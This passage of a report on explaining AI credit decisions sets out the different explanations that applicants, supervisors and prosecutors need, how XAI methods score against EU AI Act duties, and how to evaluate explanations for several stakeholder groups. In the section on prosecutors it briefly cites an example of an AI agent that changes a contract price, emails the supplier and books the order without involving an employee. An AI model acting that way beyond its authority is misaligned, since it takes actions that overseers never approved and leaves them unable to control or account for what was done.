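Both methods are lawful, but they put different reasons first. A lender can no longer pick a convenient customer for each case, as the bank could earlier, but it can still pick the method that suits it. That choice affects only the order of the reasons when there are three inputs, but it would affect which reasons the applicant sees if there were 20 inputs and room for four reasons.

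### Explaining to a supervisor

Bank supervisors look mainly at how a bank manages the risks of its models, and rarely need to know why it refused one person. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its Guideline E-23, on model risk, in September 2025 and gave banks until May 2027 to comply. It covers AI and older statistical models, including those a bank buys from outside. Under the guideline, banks should keep an inventory of their models and rate the risk of each. The higher the risk, the more thoroughly they should document, independently review and monitor the model.

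For the loan formula, a supervisor would ask why the bank takes off 10 points per missed payment, which past loans support that figure, who reviewed it, and whether it still predicts default now that interest rates have changed. These questions concern the lender's choices as much as the model, and the letter to the applicant covers none of them.

Article 11 of the AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters and performance. This documentation is meant to include detail that would make a letter to a consumer useless. A supervisor reading it also has more power than the applicant, and can demand more documents or require the bank to fix the model.

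### Explaining to a prosecutor

On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the US government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". Under the memorandum, prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight without involving an employee.

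The prosecutors' sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Prosecutors should also examine whether it was reasonable to choose "zero data retention", under which the AI supplier doesn't store prompts and outputs. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a company should be ready to explain what its AI had authority to do, how the company tracks risks and how managers hear about incidents. Telling a system to "follow the law" does not by itself make a programme effective.

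The memorandum matters because prosecutors consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when they decide how to treat the company. It creates no new legal duties and prescribes no particular way of keeping records. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system isn't a crime in itself, and under the memorandum a company can get credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. According to Smalley, catching a problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in the company's favour.

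Most XAI methods would contribute little here. Suppose prosecutors suspect that a lender knowingly misled applicants about why it refused them. Shapley values could help establish that income drove the refusals, if the lender kept the model it used at the time. They would not show who instructed the lender's chatbot to blame missed payments, or whether an employee warned a manager about it. Prosecutors would need dated instructions, messages and logs for that, which nobody can generate afterwards.

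The same refusal could thus lead to three very different explanations:

| | Applicant | Supervisor | Prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to know | Why the bank refused, and whether it was right | Whether the model is sound and the bank controls it | What people and the system did, and who knew |
| Subject of the explanation | One decision | A model over its whole life | A sequence of events |
| Useful material | Recorded inputs, reasons, changes that would reverse the decision | Documentation, independent reviews, monitoring results | Logs, instructions, warnings, model versions |
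| Typical failure | The letter is true but unusable | The file omits a known weakness | The bank has deleted the records |

These readers' needs can also conflict. A bank that deletes prompts quickly to protect its customers' privacy will have fewer records to give a prosecutor. Robinson lists the treatment of retention choices made for privacy reasons among the matters still to watch. A bank would be prudent to write down its reasons for a deletion period when it sets one.

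### Ranking XAI methods against the AI Act

An engineer who knows what a law requires still has to choose an explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to help with that choice by scoring model-agnostic methods, which work on any type of model. They took more than 100 methods from 30 surveys of the field and kept those that at least ten of the surveys cited.

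The legal expert among them then sorted the AI Act's explanation duties by who receives the explanation, what it covers and whether it comes before or after an output. Together they translated each duty into technical properties, which they marked as mandatory, preferable, partly required or not required. For Article 86, an explanation must be local and come after the decision. It should name every input that mattered and no others, stay stable across similar cases, resist manipulation to some extent, and be short. They did not require completeness.

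Next they rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced a first set of ratings, all of which the researchers changed after checking the literature. For each group of properties, they took an average in which mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partial ones 0.5. The total is the plain average of the groups, and methods of the wrong type score nothing. These are the three highest totals for each duty:

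| Duty | Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | Affected person | SHAP (0.80) | Anchors (0.68) | RuleSHAP (0.67) |
| Articles 13–14 | Deployer | SHAP (0.84) | RuleSHAP (0.70) | Partial dependence plots (0.65) |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Reader of the technical documentation | SHAP (0.76) | RuleSHAP (0.73) | Partial dependence plots (0.70) |

Anchors are short if-then rules that hold for most similar cases. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one input. DiCE, in the table below, generates counterfactuals. Surprisingly, the same method ranks first for a refused applicant, a bank and the reader of a technical file, despite much evidence that they need different things. The arithmetic for Article 86 helps explain this result.

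| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

DiCE ties with RuleSHAP for third place. It scores below SHAP because it gets 1 out of 5 for stability, as it can produce different counterfactuals each time it runs. Its robustness is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. If stability didn't count, its robustness would be 0.8 and its total would be 0.80, the same as SHAP's. The ranking for affected people thus depends on whether Article 86 requires stability, which the researchers inferred but the text doesn't mention. The order held when they shifted all the legal weights up or down by as much as 0.2, but that test still counted stability as a requirement and didn't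 vary the ratings.

The score doesn't measure whether an applicant can understand a list of Shapley values, unless shortness counts as a measure of clarity. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately left out presentation because the law seldom prescribes it, and they suggest adding counterfactuals or simple rules when readers need something easier. They also argue that the law doesn't expect a fully personal explanation and often has an "average" customer or patient in mind. That is reasonable, but one could still test whether average customers understand the explanation.

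SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are also generous, because its values depend heavily on the reference that the bank chooses. The researchers warn that the totals do not prove compliance, that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods, and that nobody has yet tried the score in a real deployment. The score can help an engineer rule out LIME for a refusal letter, but it is too coarse to separate methods that differ by a hundredth of a point.

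### Can current methods satisfy the law at all?

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues examined several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety, liability and the duty of company directors to check whether advice is plausible. They found that each area calls for explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't fully provide them. The methods fall short mainly on correctness and give no estimate of how reliable a given explanation is.

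The CJEU's later judgment makes the first of these more pressing. A post-hoc method that approximates a black box describes a procedure similar to the one the bank applied, but the judges asked for the procedure "actually applied". A bank that sends such an explanation takes a legal risk it can't easily measure, because the method usually comes without an error estimate.

The risk depends on the explanation and the model. The bank can verify a counterfactual by running its model again, and the judges regarded that kind of information as potentially sufficient. It can also avoid the problem by using a formula simple enough to describe exactly. The risk is greatest for a lender that uses a neural network and sends its customers approximate attributions. If CK's dispute is a guide, such a lender may have to defend those attributions before a court-appointed expert with access to the model.

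## How is one system's explanation evaluated for several stakeholders at once?

Most experiments with explanations test one group of people at a time. A bank that explains its scores to applicants, loan officers and auditors needs to know whether each group can use the explanation it gets. An evaluator lists the groups, collects their questions, turns each group's purpose into a task that people can pass or fail, and chooses criteria and measures. The evaluator then adds conditions with no explanation and with an empty one, recruits real members of each group, sets a pass mark for each group, and repeats the test after deployment.

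### From a list of parties to a set of tasks

The evaluator first has to decide which stakeholders to include. The usual mistake is to include only the people who build or use the system. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that local explanations mostly went to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. Even a list with several parties can leave out the person with the most to lose. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) consider a model that blocks card payments suspected of fraud, and they count three groups: compliance officers and regulators, fraud analysts and customer-service agents, and data scientists. The cardholder appears only as someone the agents have to answer. For a loan, the list should include refused applicants, and perhaps the debt advisers who read the bank's letter with them.

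Next, the evaluator collects each party's questions, either by letting people ask freely or by showing them a list of typical questions. Starting with the list is a mistake, because people may then ask only what is on it. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, recruited at a job agency and at an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. Each person had to decide whether to adopt an algorithm that predicts job prospects or a health wristband for elderly care, and could question a researcher about it in two 15-minute periods. They saw a list of questions only in the second period. People who thought a system risky asked about the intentions behind it, while people who saw little risk asked how it worked. If a bank explains only how its score works, some applicants won't learn what they wanted to know, such as why it uses a score at all.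 The participants weren't facing real decisions, though, and people who have just lost a benefit or a loan might ask other questions.

Patel's framework turns such questions into requirements for an explanation. For an evaluation, each purpose also has to become a task with a right answer. "Understand the decision" is too vague, because nobody can clearly fail at it. These tasks would suit the loan example:

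| Party | Purpose | Task | Chance of passing by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Reapply successfully | Pick the one change out of four that would lead to approval | 25% |
| Loan officer | Decide whether to follow the score | Say which of two recommendations is wrong | 50% |
| Auditor | Find unfair treatment | Identify an unfair rule that the evaluator has added to a copy of the model | Close to zero |

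The applicant's four options might be an income of 35,000 euros, a debt ratio of 30%, a debt ratio of 20%, and the correction of one missed payment. Only the 20% debt ratio would be enough, with a score of 42. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs a different task, such as saying how many points the recorded payments took off the score. The evaluator therefore needs a task for each purpose, not just for each role.

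An evaluation should include some questions that the explanation doesn't answer. In a credit-limit study for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants saw charts of what had affected an applicant's score, then judged whether a chart gave them enough information to answer a question about the result. Similarly, an applicant who has read only the debt-ratio counterfactual should say that they can't tell whether 22.5% would still be enough after a pay cut. An applicant who confidently says yes has inferred more than the bank's letter supports.

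### Choosing measures and comparison conditions

The purpose largely determines which criteria matter, but the evaluator still has to choose a measure for each one, and it is a mistake to choose by name alone. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines why faithfulness tests can give different results for the same explanation. The tests rest on different assumptions about what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results.

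Suppose the bank's letter names missed payments as the main reason for the refusal. The letter passes a test that compares the applicant with the typical approved applicant but fails one that compares the applicant with the approved customer who earns 55,000 euros, because income then matters most. The evaluator should therefore write down the claim and the comparison before scoring. Stumpf and colleagues also recommend checking fidelity and stability before any study with people, because measuring how well readers understand an explanation is of little use if the explanation is false.

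An explanation can also fail because readers don't know what its inputs mean. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lender that cites an applicant's "income", which is clear enough, and "character", which is ambiguous. They developed two questionnaires that measure how well people think they understand an input, and refined them with a sample of 1,440 people. One has eight items for numerical inputs, and the other has nine for categorical inputs. An evaluator can give them to each stakeholder group before the model is trained. Because the answers are self-reported, the questionnaires can identify doubtful inputs but can't replace a test of actual understanding.

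People's perceptions of a system often differ from their performance with it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.050) between how predictable people considered a system and how often they predicted it correctly, although another of its analyses found that people's ratings carried some information about their success. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both perceptions and performance, because the gap between them reveals over- or underconfidence. They also advise checking the results for each question, since a total can hide a question that everybody got wrong.

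The evaluator then decides what to compare the explanation with. Many experiments include people who get no explanation, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies. The usual mistake is to make only this comparison. Without also testing empty explanations, which *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes as relatively underused, an evaluator can't tell whether people benefited from the content or merely reacted to seeing some text.

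In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, write explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, then had the same models act as readers in five tasks. In one task, the readers estimated how far off each forecast was. They chose the right range 41.7% of the time with the input data, SHAP values and accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy in any task, but they raised the readers' stated confidence. Empty text had a similar effect, so the content wasn't responsible. The explanations also seemed to make the readers less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal data.

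### Recruiting, setting pass marks and testing again

Lukassen and colleagues' readers were language models, so their results don't establish how people would react. The most common mistake in recruitment is to rely on stand-ins, such as language models, students or online workers playing a role. The evaluator also has to choose which members of a group to recruit. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop held with the Partnership on AI, where participants discussed a tool that explains why someone's application to rent a flat failed. They expected brokers and well-informed applicants to do better next time, while disadvantaged applicants would keep being rejected. An overall success rate of 80% could likewise be the average of 95% among applicants who are used to dealing with banks and 65% among an equal number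 who aren't.

The evaluator should set each group's pass mark before seeing any results. Using the same mark for everyone is a mistake, because the tasks differ in how easy they are to guess. The share of the possible improvement on guessing that a pass mark requires is:

Required improvement = (pass mark − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Officers would be right half the time by guessing, so a mark of 70% requires only 40% of the possible improvement over guessing from them. The same mark requires 60% from applicants and about 70% from auditors. If people without an explanation do better than chance, their success rate is the better baseline.

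Small samples also make the results uncertain. If 30 out of 40 officers pass, the success rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The bank would need to test roughly 300 officers for a 75% success rate to show that the true rate is above 70%. Few banks could spare that many, so a narrow pass should count as provisional.

The last choice is when to repeat the test. An explanation that worked once may stop working, because the explanation itself can change how people behave. Workshop participants gave the example of a doctor who learns that a patient's weight accounts for much of a high predicted risk. The patient loses weight and the predicted risk falls, but the patient still has high blood pressure, which the model doesn't take into account. If many doctors respond this way, the model becomes less accurate. The participants also warned that an update can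 make people perform worse even if it makes the model more accurate, because the model no longer behaves as they expect. A bank should therefore retest its explanations after every update as well as at regular intervals. If it retrains its model, the 22.5% target may no longer be right.

### Two designs from Dagstuhl

Working groups at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar planned evaluations for hiring and for intensive care. Stumpf and colleagues present both as designs, without results.

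The hiring system sorts applications into those that lead to an interview and those that don't, and up to four parties want to know whether it does so fairly. All of them could use the system's confidence in its prediction. The group also matched these kinds of information to the parties:

| Party | Most useful information | What it could help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Counterfactuals | Learn what to change |
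| Hiring manager | Feature attribution | See whether the system relies on a protected characteristic |
| Watchdog, such as an ethics department or a union | Feature attribution | See whether the system relies on a protected characteristic |
| Job-centre staff (optional) | Possibly counterfactuals | Advise applicants |

A description of the system's ideal candidate could also reveal what kind of person it favours, and whether that preference is undesirable. Participants would view one of six interface designs online and then rate, from their role's perspective, how well the system does its job. The measures include perceived fairness, satisfaction, trust and actual understanding. The group thought that online workers could act as applicants but might not be able to act as hiring managers.

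This design has a serious gap because it doesn't include a version of the system that the researchers know to be unfair. Without one, people could give the same answers about a fair system as about one that only seems fair. If the researchers added a version that marks down candidates with career breaks, for example, they could count how many people in each role noticed.

The intensive-care design comes closer to a real test. One bed is free, and nurses decide which of ten patients should have it. They choose once unaided, then see an AI system's ranking of the patients by urgency and choose again. There are three conditions:

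- **Baseline:** nurses see only the ranking.
- **Counterfactuals:** they also see what would have made the system rate patient B as more urgent than patient A.
- **Feature attribution:** they also see how much each input contributed to ranking A above B.

The system is right in 80% of the cases, which the group considered fairly realistic and high enough not to turn nurses against it. The researchers would measure performance, reliance and understanding separately. They would measure performance by how often nurses choose the right patient and how far down the correct ranking their choice is. They would measure reliance by comparing each nurse's first and second choices with the system's advice. The test of understanding, which is optional, would ask nurses to predict how the system ranks new patients.

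An invented example shows why separate measures are useful. Over 20 decisions, the system gives right advice 16 times and wrong advice 4 times. A nurse who always follows it is right in 16 cases, or 80%. Another nurse follows the right advice in 14 cases and replaces the wrong advice with the right patient in 3, which makes 17 right decisions, or 85%. Their accuracy differs by only five percentage points, but the first nurse accepts wrong advice four times and the second only once.

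The design has no condition with an empty explanation, so it couldn't show whether nurses responded to the reasons or just to the extra text. It also covers only nurses, so an explanation for a family that asks why another patient got the bed would need a separate test.

### Checking what an explanation offers

Before recruiting anyone, an evaluator can check what kinds of explanation a system offers at all. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, developed a one-page form for this purpose:

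| Part of the form | What the assessor records |
|---|---|
| Basic information | Access to the source code, training data, developers and trusted experts in the field |
| Veracity | Whether the explanations are reliable, and what steps the developers took to ensure this |
| Global explanations | Whether people have adequate information on how the system works and how well |
| Features of local explanations | Whether people can customise and explore them, and whether they include the system's confidence and how far the explanation generalises |
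| Concepts used | Examples, inputs, beliefs, events, goals, actions, preferences, values |
| Questions answered | What happened or will happen, why, why not, what if, what would change the outcome, and what would leave it the same |
| Automation | Whether the system, a person or both construct the explanation |

A separate checklist for global explanations covers the system's structure, process, performance, risks, limitations and training data. Winikoff and colleagues drew the items from earlier work on stakeholders' needs, including the IEEE standard and Hoffman and colleagues' interviews, then repeatedly applied and revised the form. They use one form for all stakeholders because roles overlap. The assessor must first identify the stakeholders and their goals, since these affect what counts as an adequate explanation. For example, an elderly person with a household robot needs to know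 less about how it works than the agency that certifies it.

They applied the form to six systems. A program that generates medical images came with information on how it works and how well it performs, but could give only a confidence level for a particular image. A service robot kept a log that contained reliable answers to many questions, but developers had to extract them by hand. A taxi-scheduling system had a planning module with reliable explanations and a learning module with none. A search-and-rescue simulation and a system of several learning agents both generated reliable explanations automatically.

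The sixth system was ChatGPT, which Winikoff and colleagues used to plan a trip to Wellington. They judged it did quite well at providing explanations, but found no information on whether the explanations reflected its actual reasons. When they asked why it had left out a gelato café, it listed reasons to go there. The form records which kinds of question a system can respond to, so an assessor could tick "why not?" even for a system that responds to such questions without answering them.

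The veracity item has a more demanding test, in which the assessor looks for two cases with different outcomes and checks whether the explanation of one mentions only things that are the same in both. Suppose the bank explains the refusal by citing only the applicant's income of 28,000 euros, but would have approved someone with the same income, a debt ratio of 20% and no missed payments. Income then can't be the whole explanation. A bank can run this test in an afternoon. So far only Winikoff and colleagues have used the form, so we don't know whether other assessors would give the same answers. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that a bank could also use the form to specify what explanations a new loan system must provide.

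### Averages, minimums and separate explanations

Suppose the bank runs the full test, with a pass mark of 0.70 for every group to keep the comparison simple. These are the invented shares of people who pass their own group's task with each explanation:

| Explanation | Applicants | Officers | Auditors | Average | Lowest | Groups that reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 | Officers |
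| Counterfactual | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.25 | Applicants |
| Global (the formula) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Auditors |

Each explanation works for only one group and fails the other two, but the averages make the choice between them look unimportant. Weighting the groups by size doesn't solve this. If the bank has 10,000 refused applicants, 50 officers and 2 auditors, the counterfactual's weighted average is 0.80 even though it fails the auditors.

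Mestre and colleagues' fraud example has the same pattern. Their combined totals for five methods range only from 3.52 to 3.90. Extracted rules score 3.90 and counterfactuals 3.80, although the rules suit auditors much better than users and the reverse is true of counterfactuals. The "user" score also combines fraud analysts and customer-service agents, whose needs differ.

Another option is to require every group to reach its pass mark. All three loan explanations would then fail, so the bank would know it has to design a better one. If it has to choose one of the three anyway, it could pick the one whose lowest success rate for any group is highest. That is the feature attribution, with which 55% of applicants would still fail. This rule protects the worst-served group but ignores the others, so raising the officers' success rate from 0.75 to 0.95 would not improve an explanation's score.

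Giving each group its own explanation produces success rates of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.85, and all three groups pass. Mestre and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for card fraud, with SHAP values for every payment, counterfactuals for disputed or reviewed payments, and a weekly set of extracted rules for compliance. The rules had the highest total but take too long to compute for a system that must respond within 200 milliseconds.

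Separate explanations take more work to maintain and can confuse people who compare them. An applicant who phones the officer may find that the officer's attribution stresses a different factor from the letter, and conclude that one is wrong. The bank should also test the groups together, for example by having an officer discuss a refusal with an applicant and then asking both what would have changed the decision.

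### When one party's explanation harms another

Separate explanations help when groups differ in what they can use, but they help less when one party benefits from information that another wants to withhold. The bank's formula is a weighted sum with three weights and a constant. Readers who know it is a weighted sum can usually work out the formula from four letters that each state the inputs and the exact score. Martens and colleagues warn that competitors could reconstruct a model from its explanations in this way. But applicants could also pool their letters and do the same calculation to look for discrimination.

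EU law leaves disputes over trade secrets to the authority or the court, but an evaluator can measure how secrecy affects applicants well before a dispute reaches either one. The bank could test its letter with and without the exact score. If leaving the score out lowers applicants' success from 80% to 78%, they lose little, but if their success falls to 40%, the bank needs a much better reason for secrecy.

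Privacy has to be tested differently, because explanations that are harmless individually can reveal private information when combined. Martens and colleagues imagine a hospital technician who repeatedly requests explanations for the same patient. Each explanation mentions something different, such as age, family history or genetic markers, until the technician recognises the patient as a colleague with a high genetic risk. An evaluator who looks at one explanation at a time would miss this, so the tester should be able to request many and try to identify someone from them.

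"Gaming" is harder to judge because it can look like a legitimate response to an explanation. Partnership on AI's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* points out that explanations are often meant to let people act on them. Bhatt and colleagues add that if an explanation encourages people to game a system, the system may be using unfair or unimportant inputs. An applicant who pays off debts to reach 22.5% becomes a safer borrower, while one who moves a loan into a relative's name only lowers the reported ratio. The bank can tell whether this problem is widespread by comparing how often people who lowered their ratio after a refusal repay with how often others with the same score do.

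That argument doesn't work for card fraud, because some of the people reading the explanations are criminals. Mestre and colleagues suggest telling the customer that the bank would not have blocked a payment if the amount had been below £120 and the merchant's country had matched the customer's registered location. This would help a thief as well as an honest cardholder. Martens and colleagues describe fraudsters who learn from such explanations to split transfers, hide their location and avoid round amounts. The bank could reduce the conflict by confirming the cardholder's identity first and giving the precise limits only to its analysts. The cardholder would then get a less useful explanation, so the bank should make it easy to release the payment.

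A simpler explanation can also be less faithful, but much depends on how the bank simplifies it. Martens and colleagues contrast a list of 100 important inputs with the statement that an extra $200 of income would have been enough to get the loan. The statement is far shorter and still true. "Your income was too low" is even shorter, but it would mislead the refused applicant, who could have got the loan on the same income with lower debts.

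The bank can resolve most of this conflict by holding every version to the same minimum standard of faithfulness, then leaving out whatever a group doesn't need for its task. The minimum matters most when the explanation should also be gentle. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), which proposes a system for writing different accounts for different audiences, says patients need accessible and "non-alarming" communication. A writer who takes this advice too far could make a high risk sound low.

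### Who decides whose needs count?

Whoever chooses the parties, tasks and pass marks can largely determine the result in advance. Dhar and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital system that predicts which heart-failure patients will soon need to return. The hospital has little money for explanations and names the clinician as the intended user, which seems sensible because the clinician decides on treatment. The designers therefore choose SHAP values in a bar chart that a clinician can read quickly. The patient gets no explanation, although nobody decided that patients don't need one. Treating "the clinician" as one person also hides the difference between a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor.

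People affected by AI systems seldom take part in discussions of these problems. The Partnership on AI workshop brought together 15 people who develop machine learning, 3 designers, 6 legal experts and 9 policymakers. The participants called for affected communities to help design and evaluate explanations, but none of the four categories was for people who had been turned down by such a system. Stumpf and colleagues write that affected people usually have no part in audits held after something has gone wrong, because they don't know that the system has harmed them or lack the means to challenge it.

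A bank must set priorities among the parties, and it can make them visible by publishing its list of parties, each party's task and pass mark, and who set those tasks and marks. Refused applicants, or a consumer organisation acting for them, should write the applicants' task. If the bank writes it, the task may test whether applicants accept the decision instead of whether they can contest it. There is also a good case for guaranteeing applicants a minimum before trading off the other parties' needs, because applicants have only the letter.

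### Do layered explanations resolve the conflict?

A common reply is that nobody has to choose, because an explanation can have layers. The bank's letter might begin with the debt-ratio target, continue with the recorded inputs and the points deducted for each, and end with the formula. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop wanted people to be able to control how much detail they get. One described a clinician who explains a prediction to a patient in conversation and gives the statistics only if the patient asks.

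Layered explanations can ease the conflict between simplicity and faithfulness, since a short first page is acceptable if the rest is available. They may also save money. Martens and colleagues imagine a card company that spends one cent explaining each of its 100 million daily transactions. This comes to $1 million a day, mostly for customers who don't want an explanation. The company would spend much less if it generated the details only on request.

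But the reply assumes people will find the layer they need. Schmude and colleagues' participants had trouble locating information and judging how well they understood it, and someone who wrongly thinks they have understood has no reason to read on. Suppose 75% of applicants who want to contest a refusal could do so after reading the second page, but only 40% turn to it. If those who stop at the first page fail, the success rate is 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%. An evaluator who hands everyone the second page would report 75%. A fair test has to start everyone at the first page and include those who never read further in the results.

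Layering an explanation does little to settle disputes over disclosure, because a fraudster or a competitor can open the details as easily as an honest customer. If the bank restricts the deeper layers, it has to decide who may open them. Dhar and colleagues warn against giving developers rich, layered explanations while giving the people affected vague ones. A bank that reserved the second page for its own staff would be doing this, and an applicant who disputes two missed payments could not find out how many points they took off the score.
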